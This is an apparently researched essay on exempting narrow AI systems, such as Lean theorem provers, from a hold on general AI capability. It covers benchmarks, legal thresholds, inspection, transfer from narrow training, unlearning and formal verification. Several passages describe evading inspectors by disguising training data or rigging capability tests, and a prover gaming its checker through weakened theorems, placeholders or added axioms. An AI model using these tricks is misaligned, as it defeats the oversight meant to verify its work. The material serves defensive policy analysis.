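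Ren and colleagues tested whether safety benchmarks measure anything separate from general capability. They ranked models by their general component and by their score on a safety benchmark, then calculated how well the two rankings agreed. They counted correlations below 40% as low, and ordinary capability tests correlated with each other at 67.5% on average. Two popular measures of alignment with human preferences correlated with general capability about as strongly. MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to 80 conversations, correlated at 78.7%, and Chatbot Arena, in which people vote between two anonymous models, at 62.1%. The correlations with training compute alone were almost identical.

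Safetywashing, the paper's title, means presenting such gains in capability as progress on safety. If a hold exempts safety work, a company could get permission for a safety project and report a large improvement on a safety benchmark when it had actually made a more capable general model. Ren and colleagues found it hard to predict which safety tests would be independent of capability, so they recommend that every new test report its correlation with capability. An authority could require the same before accepting a benchmark as proof that a project qualified for the exemption. But the correlation is calculated across models of very different sizes, so it would not be enough to show that a small change to one model had raised its general capability.

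Nobody has settled why one component explains so much. Epoch AI describes two possibilities, which it calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, models have one underlying ability, and anything that improves it improves everything. In the contingent case, the abilities are separate, but customers want models that do everything, so developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. The Claude pattern is weak evidence for the contingent case, since Anthropic concentrated on programming and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

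If general ability is deep, regulators could cap one good measure and be fairly confident that they had capped the rest, but a narrow project that improved the underlying ability would improve other abilities too. If general ability is contingent, narrow projects are safer to exempt, but the index is easier to evade. Once the law capped the average of 41 tests, a company could improve its models at whatever those tests leave out. The correlations come from a period in which developers were trying to improve models at everything, and they might weaken as soon as a rule gave developers a reason to improve only some abilities.

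### Where the law has drawn the line

European and American officials have already had to write a definition, although neither was trying to stop anything.

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties, such as publishing a summary of the training data, on developers of "general-purpose" models. In guidelines issued in July 2025, the European Commission treated a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it could generate language, images from text or video from text. The test is only indicative. A model that meets both conditions is exempt if it can perform only a narrow set of tasks, and the Commission's examples include a large model that only transcribes speech.

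The prover's 3 × 10²³ FLOP exceeds the Commission's figure. Lawyers would have to decide whether a proof in Lean counts as language, but a model that could write nothing else would probably qualify for the narrow exception. If the team instead modified an existing general model, it would take on the developer's duties only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the prover's training would add 10%, so the team would take on no new duties. MIRI's draft would forbid the same project outright. The Commission can be lenient because a model it misclassifies escapes some paperwork, whereas a model misclassified under a hold would escape the limit on general capability.

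President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA and proteins, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but it remains a useful precedent because it reversed the usual assumption that narrow systems are safer. A model trained only on biology may be dangerous at an amount of training compute where a general model is harmless. An exemption for biosecurity would therefore need its own compute ceiling.

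### Inspecting the prover

A company could evade any written definition by lying about what it is training. Suppose a hold like MIRI's is in force, and a company declares a run of 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train a theorem prover from scratch but actually intends to train a general language model. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about that much computing in 2020. If algorithms have improved threefold each year since, the same amount would now achieve what took roughly 700 times as much computing then. Inspectors would have several chances to catch the company, and each kind of check catches a different trick.

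The training data give the clearest signal. As a rule of thumb, which Ren and colleagues also use, training takes six operations per parameter per token. A model with seven billion parameters could therefore process about seven trillion tokens within the declared budget. People have written nowhere near that much formal mathematics, so nearly all of an honest prover's data would have to be its own attempts at proofs, with the results of checking them in Lean. That data would look quite different from trillions of tokens of web pages.

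A cleverer company would mix in a little ordinary text. Even 5% of seven trillion tokens is about 350 billion, more than GPT-3 was trained on. But an inspector could catch this by reading documents chosen at random. If 5% of the documents are ordinary text, a sample of 100 has only a 0.6% chance of including none of them. At 1%, the inspector would need about 500 documents for similar confidence. A program could also strip out comments, where Lean permits English, and flag theorems that contain long strings of text.

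All this assumes that the company shows inspectors the data it actually used. Inspectors could check this by repeating parts of the training. The company would save the state of the model at regular intervals, and inspectors would pick some intervals at random, run those training steps again on trusted chips and compare the results. Scher compares this to cryptocurrency, where users can verify a computation much faster than it was performed. If the run had 10,000 intervals and inspectors repeated 100 of them, the extra work would be 1% of the total, or about 50 minutes on a thousand H100 chips. Chips seldom reproduce each other's arithmetic exactly, so inspectors would have to allow some difference, and a company might try to hide cheating within that allowance.

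A list of approved architectures would help less with this lie. Developers use much the same kind of neural network for proofs as for prose, so a standard design reveals little about a system's purpose. The list does more to stop a project from inventing a cheaper training method. A restricted vocabulary would reveal more about purpose, because a model that can output only the symbols of a formal language is awkward to turn into a chatbot.

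After the training run, inspectors could test the model. A real prover trained from scratch should score about 25% on four-option general knowledge questions, the result of random guessing, and should have very high perplexity on English text. A company that cheated might have trained its model to fail these tests. To check for this, inspectors could briefly train a copy on ordinary text, because a model that had been secretly trained on English would recover it far faster than a model that had never seen English could learn it.

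Tests are much less decisive for a prover that began as a general model. Inspectors would have to decide whether the new training had added to the model's existing general ability. They could compare its index scores before and after the training, but the uncertainty in both scores would hide a small real gain.

Monitoring chips could instead show how much computing happened and whether it was training. Scher describes three methods. Ideally, in his view, chips would report on their own work, but present chips are not secure enough against a hostile government that owns them and has physical access. Authorities could also limit the bandwidth between groups of chips. A group running a finished model sends out little more than text, while groups that train one model together must constantly exchange updates to its weights. For a model of seven billion parameters, each exchange would be about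 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Better methods of training across scattered chips would make this limit less effective. The third method, already described, is to repeat part of the work, and only this method could show whether a permitted run was about theorems.

In August 2025 Scher counted three substantial papers on checking how chips are used, one of them his own, and described the field as early-stage, without settled answers. He was more confident about finding the chips. One H100 draws about as much power as an average home, so a large data centre uses as much as a town, and he believes that about three factories make the essential part of nearly all AI chips. He was unsure whether governments could find small clusters. Because the research is at this stage, the full draft by Scher and colleagues would begin with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips,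 and move to tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips as engineers develop them.

Inspection also has to continue after approval, because whoever holds a model's weights can train it further. Sixteen H100s, the most that anyone could keep outside a declared site, would reach 10²³ FLOP in about 73 days if they ran half the time at the speed Scher and colleagues assume. That much training could be enough to restore the general abilities of a prover built on a general model, but it would add little to a prover that had seen only formal mathematics and would have to be taught everything else. The simplest precaution is to keep the weights at the inspected site and release only the proofs. Users would lose little, because anyone can check a proof in Lean on an ordinary computer.

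## Whether narrow training raises general ability

Inspectors who test a prover before and after its training need to know how much that training is likely to raise its general ability. Researchers have studied this mostly in models with between half a billion and 32 billion weights, which are far smaller than the leading ones.

The results of narrow training depend heavily on whether it starts from scratch or from a model pretrained on broad text. Narrow training may help a pretrained model use what it has already learned.

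### Training a general model on puzzles

In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) applied RL to Qwen2.5-7B, a general chat model with seven billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba. They trained it on fewer than 5,000 "knights and knaves" puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out from their statements who is which. A program generated the puzzles and their answers, so it could also check the model's solutions and assign rewards. The model's score on such puzzles rose from 19% to 89%. It also improved at competition mathematics, which the training did not include, scoring 125% higher on past papers of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and 38% higher on those of the easier American Mathematics Competitions.

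Those gains are relative, so a model that solved four AIME problems in 100 would solve nine after a rise of 125%. The model's answers in the study also became about four times longer during training, so some of the improvement may come from a habit of working longer before answering. Xie and colleagues warn that their dataset was small and that the result may not carry over to large-scale mathematics or programming.

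Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, repeated the experiment with the base version of the same model. Training on knights and knaves puzzles raised its score on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, from 56.4% to 68.4%. Training on mathematics itself raised the score to 76.0%, so the puzzles gave about three-fifths of that gain. The model's AIME score rose from 10% to 20%, but that test had only 30 problems, so the difference was three correct answers.

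In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used RL to train four copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a smaller pretrained model, each on 5,000 examples from a different subject. They then tested every copy on all four subjects. The table gives the gain in percentage points between the start and end of training.

| Subject of training | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
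|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Every kind of training improved performance in mathematics, and training on logic helped almost as much as training on mathematics. Performance on logic and puzzles improved little unless the model trained on them directly. Yang and colleagues suspect that pretraining explains this. The model had probably read a great deal of mathematics, a fair amount of science and few logic puzzles, and RL on almost anything taught it to use what it had read. They did not test this by changing the pretraining data. If they are right, narrow training mostly brings out ability that the original developer had already trained into the model, and the broadest base models would have the most to bring out.

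### How much of the gain is only better answering

Narrow training may simply teach a model how to answer tests. A model fresh from pretraining often fails to answer in the form a test requires. It may keep writing after the answer or never state one. RL on any subject with checkable answers teaches it to think, stop and put the answer in the right place, which would raise its scores on every test without improving its reasoning.

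In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the gain in science scores after mathematics training is hard to call an improvement in science. The test was GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions that normally offer four options, so guessing should score about 25%. Before training, the copies scored between 8% and 11%, so they must often have failed to give an answer that the grader could read. After mathematics training, the score was 19.6%, still worse than guessing.

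*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) largely avoided the problem by using models that could already follow instructions before RL. It compared 18 openly available RL-trained models with their pre-RL versions on 16 tests, including ones in law, finance and medicine. On average, the models gained 2.87 percentage points on the kinds of task in their RL data and lost 3.19 points on other kinds. One model trained on programming gained 30 points at programming and lost 23 on other tasks.

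The developers of those 18 models had used different methods, so Hu and colleagues also ran their own experiment. They trained three copies of a model with 1.5 billion weights, each on 40,000 problems in either mathematics, programming or knowledge-based reasoning. Training on mathematics helped with programming and vice versa, but neither helped with law or finance. Training on knowledge-based reasoning helped with both mathematics and programming. The model was very small, and it had already learned to reason at length by imitating a larger one, which may have left less for RL to add.

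A stricter measure can separate new ability from more reliable use of old ability. It gives a model 32 attempts at each problem and counts the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. A model that has only become more consistent gains little on this measure, because it could already find the answer occasionally. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier puzzle experiments such as *Logic-RL* could not separate new ability from greater consistency, because they mainly reported success on a single attempt.

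In one study, researchers trained OLMo3-7B, an open instruction-following model that had not been through RL, on four kinds of grid puzzle and no mathematics. The share of 100 very hard olympiad problems it could solve within 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. Seven of those 20 points came from the first stage, in which the model imitated worked puzzle solutions written by a DeepSeek reasoning model. The other 13 came from RL that also rewarded unusual correct solutions. Using ordinary RL instead added only six points.

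To find out why, Maniparambil and colleagues sorted the model's written reasoning into nine kinds of step. Before training, it hardly ever proposed a guess to test or went back after a failure. After imitating the puzzle solutions, it did both when working on mathematics. They conclude that the model got better at searching and checking what it already knew, without gaining new mathematical content. This is good evidence that some transfer is real, though it comes from one model and 100 problems. On another set of 123 competition problems, the best version beat the model that had only imitated puzzle solutions by 3.3 points, or about four problems. The worked solutions also came from a much stronger general model, so OLMo3-7B may have picked up a general reasoner's habits along with skill at puzzles.

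Training on mathematics is more like training the prover. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems, rewarding each correct final answer. The model's score rose from 29.7% to 40.6% on a programming test, from 42.6% to 57.7% on GPQA and from 10.7% to 65.4% on a planning test. Its score for following instructions hardly changed, from 69.2% to 70.0%.

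Huan and colleagues sum up such results in an index:

transfer index = 100 × (average relative gain outside mathematics ÷ average relative gain in mathematics)

The index was 29 for four tests that need little reasoning, which suggests that more than a quarter of the gain in mathematics spread to quite different skills. But it would be about 5 without one test of answering questions in conversation, on which the base model scored only 10% and the trained model 28%. A relative gain from a very low starting score can easily dominate an average like this, and the answering effect is likely to be largest when starting scores are low.

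Some transfer therefore still appears in the stricter tests. It is strongest between subjects that need long chains of checkable steps. This is a problem for a prover built on a general model, because programming and mathematics are two of the skills that AI research most needs.

### When narrow training damages other skills

Narrow training can also make a model worse at other tasks. Huan and colleagues trained another copy of their model to imitate a larger Qwen model's worked solutions to the same mathematics problems. It scored 85.0% on MATH500, close to the RL copy's 87.8%. But its score fell from 69.2% to 42.3% on following instructions, and from 35.7% to 2.3% on a test of spotting false statements.

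Researchers compared each trained copy's wording with what the base model would have chosen. When asked for an email telling a manager of a resignation, the RL copy ranked 14 tokens differently from the base model, and the copy trained by imitation ranked 158 differently. Many of those 158 were words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which suit a long calculation but not a resignation email.

RL on one task can also lower a model's scores on others. Li and colleagues trained a base model on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, and its average programming score fell from 67.5% to 29.6%. The chat version of the same model lost only about two points. In the same study, programming practice raised the chat version's MATH500 score from 69.0% to 72.0% but lowered the base model's from 56.4% to 50.8%, apparently because the rigid form of the code data made the base model's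 other answers harder for the grader to extract. The order of training matters as well. Yang and colleagues trained a model on science and then on mathematics, and the second round lowered its GPQA score from 38.3% to 25.4%.

When narrow training lowers a model's scores on most other tasks, the model may still have abilities that a little more training would recover. A regulator therefore can't rely on the low scores alone to conclude that a project is compatible with a hold on general capability.

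### A small experiment close to the prover

Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, trained a model on formal checks and then tested it on informal mathematics. They started from 6,748 true theorems in undergraduate algebra and analysis and removed one condition at a time to make false statements. For example, "every prime greater than 2 is odd" becomes false without "greater than 2", with 2 as the counterexample. Filtering left 4,707 false statements, each with a short Python program that checks whether a proposed counterexample works. These checks are weaker than proofs in Lean, but a team member who reviewed 177 of the programs' decisions by hand found 97.7% of them correct.

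Zouak and colleagues first trained Qwen3-4B to imitate correct counterexamples, which raised its success rate on new false statements only from 30% to 35%. The model also learned to treat every statement as false. In the training format, it recognised 27% of true theorems before the imitation stage and none afterwards. RL that rewarded only valid counterexamples then raised its success on false statements to 50% and its recognition of true ones to 65%. A reward that also gave partial credit worked equally well on false statements but left recognition of true ones at 34%. This small change in the reward evidently affected what the model learned beyond its task, so two projects with the same purpose and data could differ considerably in how well their training transfers to other tasks.

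The trained model also improved on informal mathematics, including school word problems and MATH500, without being trained on any of it. However, the untrained model scored only 13% on MATH500, while the similar four-billion-parameter base model that Yang and colleagues used began at about 40%. The low score suggests that the grader was missing correct answers, so part of the improvement may again be in how the model presents its answers. The test of true theorems contains no false ones, so a model that called everything true would get full marks.

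The RL took about nine hours on one gaming graphics card. At roughly 10¹⁴ operations a second, that is at most about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about 1/30,000 of what the draft by Scher and colleagues allows for further training of an existing model. If narrow RL on a general model does raise general ability, no practical limit on training compute would prevent projects of this size. The comparison of specialised and general provers covers whether large provers that write Lean proofs also become better at ordinary mathematics.

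### Training from scratch on one kind of data

Experiments on models trained from scratch are rarer, and the best of them concerns program code. In *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) trained 64 models at the AI company Cohere, most with 470 million weights. In one experiment, they trained six models on 200 billion tokens each and varied the share of code from 0% to 100%.

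The model whose training data was a quarter code did best at reasoning in ordinary language, scoring 3.4% higher than the model trained only on text (all percentages here are relative differences). Reasoning scores stayed at about that level until code made up three-quarters of the data, then fell quickly. The model trained only on code scored 18.3% lower than the text-only model on reasoning and 86% lower on general knowledge questions, but it was the best of the six at programming, with 2.6 times the score of the model trained on a quarter code.

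Training on narrow data did not hurt this model within its own subject, and the model kept some ability outside it. It beat guessing on all the reasoning tests that Aryabumi and colleagues compared, perhaps because code files contain comments in English. The fall of 18.3% understates how much reasoning ability the model lacked, because guessing alone earns a fair score on many such tests. A prover trained on formal proofs without comments would see far less English and should be narrower still.

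In another, less reassuring experiment, they compared a model trained on 400 billion tokens of text with one trained on 200 billion tokens of code, then 200 billion tokens of a mixture of 90% text and 10% code. The model that began with code was 8.8% better at reasoning, although it was trained on about half as much ordinary text. By their figures, it was also about 14% worse at general knowledge. The same pattern held for models with 2.8 billion weights.

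A narrow model can therefore be a good starting point for training a general one. During a hold, someone who obtained the weights of a large specialised system might be able to train a general model from them with less computing than from scratch. This is probably easier with a code model than with a model of formal proofs or protein sequences, because code is closer to ordinary text. The risk is still a reason to keep the weights of even a thoroughly narrow system at the inspected site.

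### Taking one subject out of a general model

Other researchers study how to make a general model that lacks one ability, usually a dangerous one. Their methods differ in when they are applied and how durable the removal is.

Filtering removes text about a subject before training, so the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this with text on dangerous biology, using open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on texts about biological threats, and showed no measurable loss of other abilities. But they could still reason about dangerous information and use it if a user supplied it.

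Filtering whole documents discards a lot of harmless text, because a news article may be removed for a single medical sentence. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual tokens instead. This reduced the model's medical ability as much as document filtering did, and did less damage to its other abilities. It also worked better in larger models and held up against attempts to retrain the model. According to the paper, the filter is imprecise because it should ideally remove the tokens that build a dangerous capability, but its classifier can only look for tokens related to the subject.

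Another method lets the model learn the subject but confines what it learns to weights that the developer can delete. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the idea. In ordinary training, the model predicts the next token, and an algorithm called backpropagation calculates a gradient for every weight, which is the direction and amount by which changing that weight would alter the error. Each weight then moves a little against its gradient. Gradient routing adds one factor to this rule:

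new weight = old weight − learning rate × mask × gradient

To remove biology, for example, a developer would do the following.

1. Set aside a small group of weights for biology, before training starts.
2. Label as much of the biological text in the training data as possible.
3. When the model reads labelled text, use all the weights to predict the next token, as usual.
4. During the update, set the mask to 1 for the biology weights and 0 for the others, so that only the biology weights learn from this text.
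5. On other text, leave the mask at 1 everywhere.
6. After training, set the biology weights to zero.

If a weight of 0.50 has a gradient of 0.2 and the learning rate is 0.1, it moves to 0.48 when its mask is 1 and stays at 0.50 when its mask is 0. Over billions of tokens, this masking should leave most of the model's biology knowledge in the weights that the developer will delete.

The obvious weakness is that nobody can label all the biological text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested an improved version, selective gradient masking, which masks the weight updates directly. Once training was under way, unlabelled biological text also mostly changed the biology weights, even without a mask. This is probably because those weights already contributed most to predicting biological text, so they received most of the update.

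*Beyond Data Filtering* compared selective gradient masking with two kinds of data filtering in models trained on Wikipedia. Weak filtering removed only the articles classified as biology. Strict filtering also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science, because they can contain biology too, so the model also lost knowledge of those subjects. Selective gradient masking removed more biology knowledge than either kind of filtering for the same loss of other knowledge. Restoring that knowledge also took about seven times as many further training steps as it did after a standard unlearning method.

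Unlearning needs the least compute, because it starts from a finished general model and trains it not to show an ability. Its effects are also the least durable. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) found that a few steps of further training bring the ability back, because the model's weights still contain it even though its outputs have changed. This happened even in an idealised case, where the model was trained to imitate another that had never seen the unwanted material.

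Lee and colleagues solved this with distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate the outputs of an existing one. If the existing model has been through unlearning, its outputs no longer show the unwanted ability, so the new model never acquires it. Their less compute-intensive version adds random noise to part of the unlearned model's weights and then repairs the damage by distillation. At its strongest setting, it resisted retraining about as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computing. If the same ratio held for a model as large as DeepSeek-V3, the repair would still take about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the ceiling in MIRI's draft.

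### Keeping one subject and removing the rest

All these methods remove one subject and keep everything else. An exemption for narrow systems needs a model that keeps one subject and lacks the rest, and there has been much less work on that. Such a model is also harder to check. To find out whether a model has lost biology, an inspector can test it on biology and then try to retrain it on biology. To establish that a prover can do nothing but prove theorems, the inspector would have to do the same for every other subject that matters.

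*Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs* (2023), an essay on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical AI safety research, proposed that developers should give language models only the abilities that their purpose requires. It distinguished making a model incapable of a list of harmful things from making it incapable of almost anything outside its task. Almost all the experiments on removing abilities take the first approach.

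Evan Hubinger described an ambitious form of specialised training in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). His "STEM AI" would train only on problems in mathematics, science and engineering, without data about people. A system that models humans poorly should be less able to deceive or manipulate them. That would be valuable, but only the system's knowledge of people would be narrow. It might still design chips, write algorithms and improve other AI systems, so a hold on general capability would probably have to forbid it.

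Each removal method could be reversed to keep one ability and remove the rest. For filtering, the reverse is to train from scratch on one subject, as Aryabumi and colleagues did with code. This works where the subject has enough data, but people have written very little formal mathematics. For gradient routing, the developer would send the training updates from everything except theorem proving to the weights marked for deletion. However, a general model's skill at proofs probably relies on planning and checking that it also uses elsewhere. Deleting the weights that contain those skills would make the prover worse, while keeping them would leave part of the general ability in place.

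Distillation looks more promising. A general model could write millions of formal proofs, Lean could discard the wrong ones, and a student with random starting weights could train on the rest. The student would have plenty of data and would see only its teacher's proofs. The data must contain nothing else, because the teacher's informal reasoning might also pass on its general habits. Maniparambil and colleagues trained a model only on puzzle solutions, but the solutions included a general model's reasoning in English, and the trained model's mathematics improved before any RL.

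Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, such a student would probably count as a new model because none of its weights come from the old one, so the stricter limit on further training would not apply. A company could use the same method to copy a general model's wider abilities into a student, so inspectors would have to read the teacher's outputs as well as the code that trained the student.

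## Formal verification: specialised provers and general models

Provers are obvious candidates for an exemption because a computer can check everything they produce. How much an exemption would achieve depends on how good narrow provers are and how much of their skill came from the general models their developers started with.

### How a machine-checked proof works

The function below, written in Lean, takes two whole numbers and returns the larger one.

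```
def larger (a b : Nat) : Nat :=
  if a ≤ b then b else a
```

Its specification is a theorem about every possible pair of inputs:

```
theorem larger_ok (a b : Nat) :
  a ≤ larger a b ∧ b ≤ larger a b
```

In words, the result is at least as large as both *a* and *b*. Two cases cover every pair of numbers. If *a* ≤ *b*, the function returns *b*. The theorem then requires *a* ≤ *b*, which is the assumption, and *b* ≤ *b*, which is always true. Otherwise *b* is smaller than *a*, the function returns *a*, and the same reasoning works with the letters exchanged. Lean accepts the theorem after checking that every step follows from a rule or an earlier step.

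Lean would reject a proof that covered only one of these cases. It would also reject every attempted proof if the programmer had swapped the two results by mistake. Given 1 and 2, the function would then return 1, which is not at least 2, so the theorem would be false. Lean would accept a proof that the theorem is false.

However, Lean would also accept the theorem for a function that returned *a* + *b*, since the sum of two whole numbers is at least as large as each of them. The programmer wanted the larger number but wrote a specification that allows other answers. Adding the condition that the result equals *a* or *b* would rule those answers out.

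### Trusting the checker instead of the prover

Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ possible strings of 100 symbols, and only a few of them might prove a given theorem. Checking a single string is quick. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) notes that Metamath, another formal language for mathematics, has a checker of only 300 lines of Python.

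A person can read a 300-line proof checker and become confident that it is correct. She can then use proofs from a system she does not understand, or even one she suspects of working against her, because the checker should reject any proof of a false theorem, whatever its source. Lean's kernel, which makes the final decision on whether to accept a proof, is longer than 300 lines but still far smaller than the model that searches for proofs.

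A prover can still try to get around the checker. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Amazon Web Services, describes three tricks. The prover could weaken the theorem, use Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, or add a new axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. An axiom that 0 = 1 would make every theorem provable. The paper's system, EasyProver, freezes the text of the theorem so that the model can change only the proof. It then ignores the model's own report of success and relies on a separate program, which compiles the finished file, rejects any placeholder and allows only axioms on an approved list.

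People still have to trust that the theorem expresses what they meant and that it describes the program that will run. Ganguly and colleagues had a model write programs in Rust, a language popular for secure software, and used a tool called Aeneas to translate them into Lean. They then ran both versions on the same inputs and kept only the programs whose outputs matched. This comparison is a test, so it gives weaker assurance than the proof that follows.

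### Programmes that rest safety on proof

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proof is the only path to guaranteed control of AGI, since even a superintelligent system cannot do what is provably impossible. Their plan relies on proof-carrying code, which is a program with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification. Producing such a program requires discovering the algorithm, writing the specification and the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. AI would do most of this work, but humans would write the specification, with AI helping them notice omissions.

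They would also build hardware that runs a program only if it has a valid proof. In their example, a terrorist group uses AI to make and spread a deadly virus. The AI that designs molecules, the machine that synthesises DNA and the drones that carry the virus would each need a proof of safety before they acted, so the attack could fail at any stage.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect the most powerful deployed programs to be ordinary code, which AI tools would write by extracting what neural networks have learned. The networks themselves look too messy to verify. Tegmark describes a toy case in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. A network had learned to add, an automated tool turned its method into Python, and a proof in the verification language Dafny showed that the Python adds all numbers correctly, including numbers outside the training data. Addition is far simpler than conversation or medical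 advice, and nobody has done the same for a large language model.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) generalised the approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They ask for a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier produces a checkable proof that, if the world model is right, the system meets the specification. The proof can set an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

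Dalrymple also founded Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. The programme set aside £18 million for a team to develop specialised machine learning for this work, but cancelled that part in November 2025. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the last four or five frontier models had all been more capable than he expected, so he now thought general models would soon supply many of the necessary abilities "by default". Ammann adds in the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind such checks had become less likely.

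Ammann, who now directs the programme, has moved the £18 million into open-source tools that any AI system can use to write and check proofs. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and its applications now focus on cybersecurity. In early December 2026, ARIA was still using its *Safeguarded AI* page to invite teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. The teams would work in eight-week cycles while a separate partner attacked each finished system.

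### How developers built specialised provers

Specialised provers made progress before general models were much good at mathematics. Tegmark and Omohundro report that an OpenAI system proved 56.5% of Metamath theorems in 2020 and a Meta system proved 82.6% in 2022.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which its developers described in *Nature* in November 2025, learned by reinforcement learning on millions of problems that a version of the general model Gemini had translated into Lean. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the five problems outside geometry, taking up to three days on one of them. AlphaProof's own network was fairly narrow, with about three billion weights, and was first trained on public code and mathematical text.

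Other developers started from general language models. DeepSeek built the largest version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on the base version of DeepSeek-V3, and Goedel-Prover-V2 builds on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Because these provers are general models with added narrow training, the evidence on transfer applies to them more than to AlphaProof.

Specialised training brought rapid gains. PutnamBench contains Lean versions of more than 600 problems from the Putnam, a difficult American contest for undergraduates. According to results collected by Ganguly and colleagues, Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 13.0% of them in 2025. The first Seed-Prover, from the Chinese company ByteDance, solved 50.4% in the same year. By December, its successor, Seed-Prover 1.5, had reached 87.9% after RL in which the model worked with Lean and related tools over many steps.

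### General models with a proof assistant

In *Numina-Lean-Agent*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did no training and instead gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 tools to run Lean, search its libraries and consult other general models. The system solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, as did AxiomProver, a closed system from Axiom Math. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11, and Harmonic's prover, Aristotle, solved 10. Liu and colleagues budgeted about $50 for most problems and about $300 and $1,000 for the two hardest, for a total of roughly $1,800.

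One of the tools had Google's Gemini 3 Pro write a proof in ordinary mathematical prose, look for mistakes and revise the proof up to 20 times. Claude then translated the proof into Lean. The system solved four problems without this tool and 11 with it. It solved the last problem after a helper agent worked on the key step separately, starting from a hint by OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in finding the argument. A general model could find it in English, but a prover trained only on formal proofs would need another way. AlphaProof shows that searching directly in Lean can work, but the evidence is weaker because it left two of its five problems unsolved.

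By October 2026, general models could solve nearly every problem in these tests. EasyProver uses Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 without further training. One agent can launch others to try different strategies or prove intermediate results, and the hardest proofs took more than 300 agents. EasyProver solved 669 of 672 PutnamBench problems, all 12 from the 2025 Putnam and all six from the 2026 IMO. Ganguly and colleagues caution that Fable 5 may have seen informal solutions to some of these problems in training. They did not test the model with Lean alone, so it is unclear how much of the score came from the software around it.

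In the same month, OpenAI published a large set of mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. Readers can rely on those proofs if the formal statements match the claims in the text, but mathematicians have to review the other manuscripts in the usual way.

### Proofs about programs

An exemption would mostly protect work on proving that programs are correct, and Olympiad problems are a poor guide to that work. In 2025, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues tested general models on what they called vericoding, which means writing both a program and its proof from a formal specification. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus, a verification tool for Rust, and 27% in Lean.

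Ganguly and colleagues compiled newer results for tasks in which the model mainly has to supply the proof. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each kind of system completed. The first two columns give the range across several systems. These systems had 128 attempts at each task in the first three tests and eight in NTP4VC, a set of 600 proof tasks from industrial software. Goedel-Code-Prover is a specialised system trained to break a goal into smaller ones.

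| Test | General models | Specialised provers | Goedel-Code-Prover | EasyProver with Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA | 10.6–19.6 | 15.9–24.3 | 68.8 | 100 |
| CLEVER | 11.2–23.6 | 23.0–25.5 | 54.0 | 79.0 |
| AlgoVeri | 5.2–18.2 | 19.5–23.4 | 62.3 | 100 |
| NTP4VC | 0–1.7 | 2.2–3.0 | not reported | 99.5 |

With equal attempts, the specialised provers usually beat the general models slightly, but better search helped far more. EasyProver's lead partly reflects its long runs with many agents, and its figures also count disproofs of the original theorem as successes. Its CLEVER score covers only the 143 of 161 tasks that worked in its version of Lean. Still, a newer general model with good software has clearly overtaken these specialised systems. The closest specially trained competitor on VERINA was Aristotle, which settled 96.8% of the tasks in 2025.

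Proofs about real code are harder. If a program stores each number in eight bits, the largest it can hold is 255. A program that averages 200 and 100 by adding them first would fail because it would need to store 300, even though the average is only 150. A proof about the real program has to rule out such failures at every step and follow loops and changes to stored data. Ganguly and colleagues built a new test, AEGIS, from Rust solutions to competitive programming problems, with previously unpublished statements.

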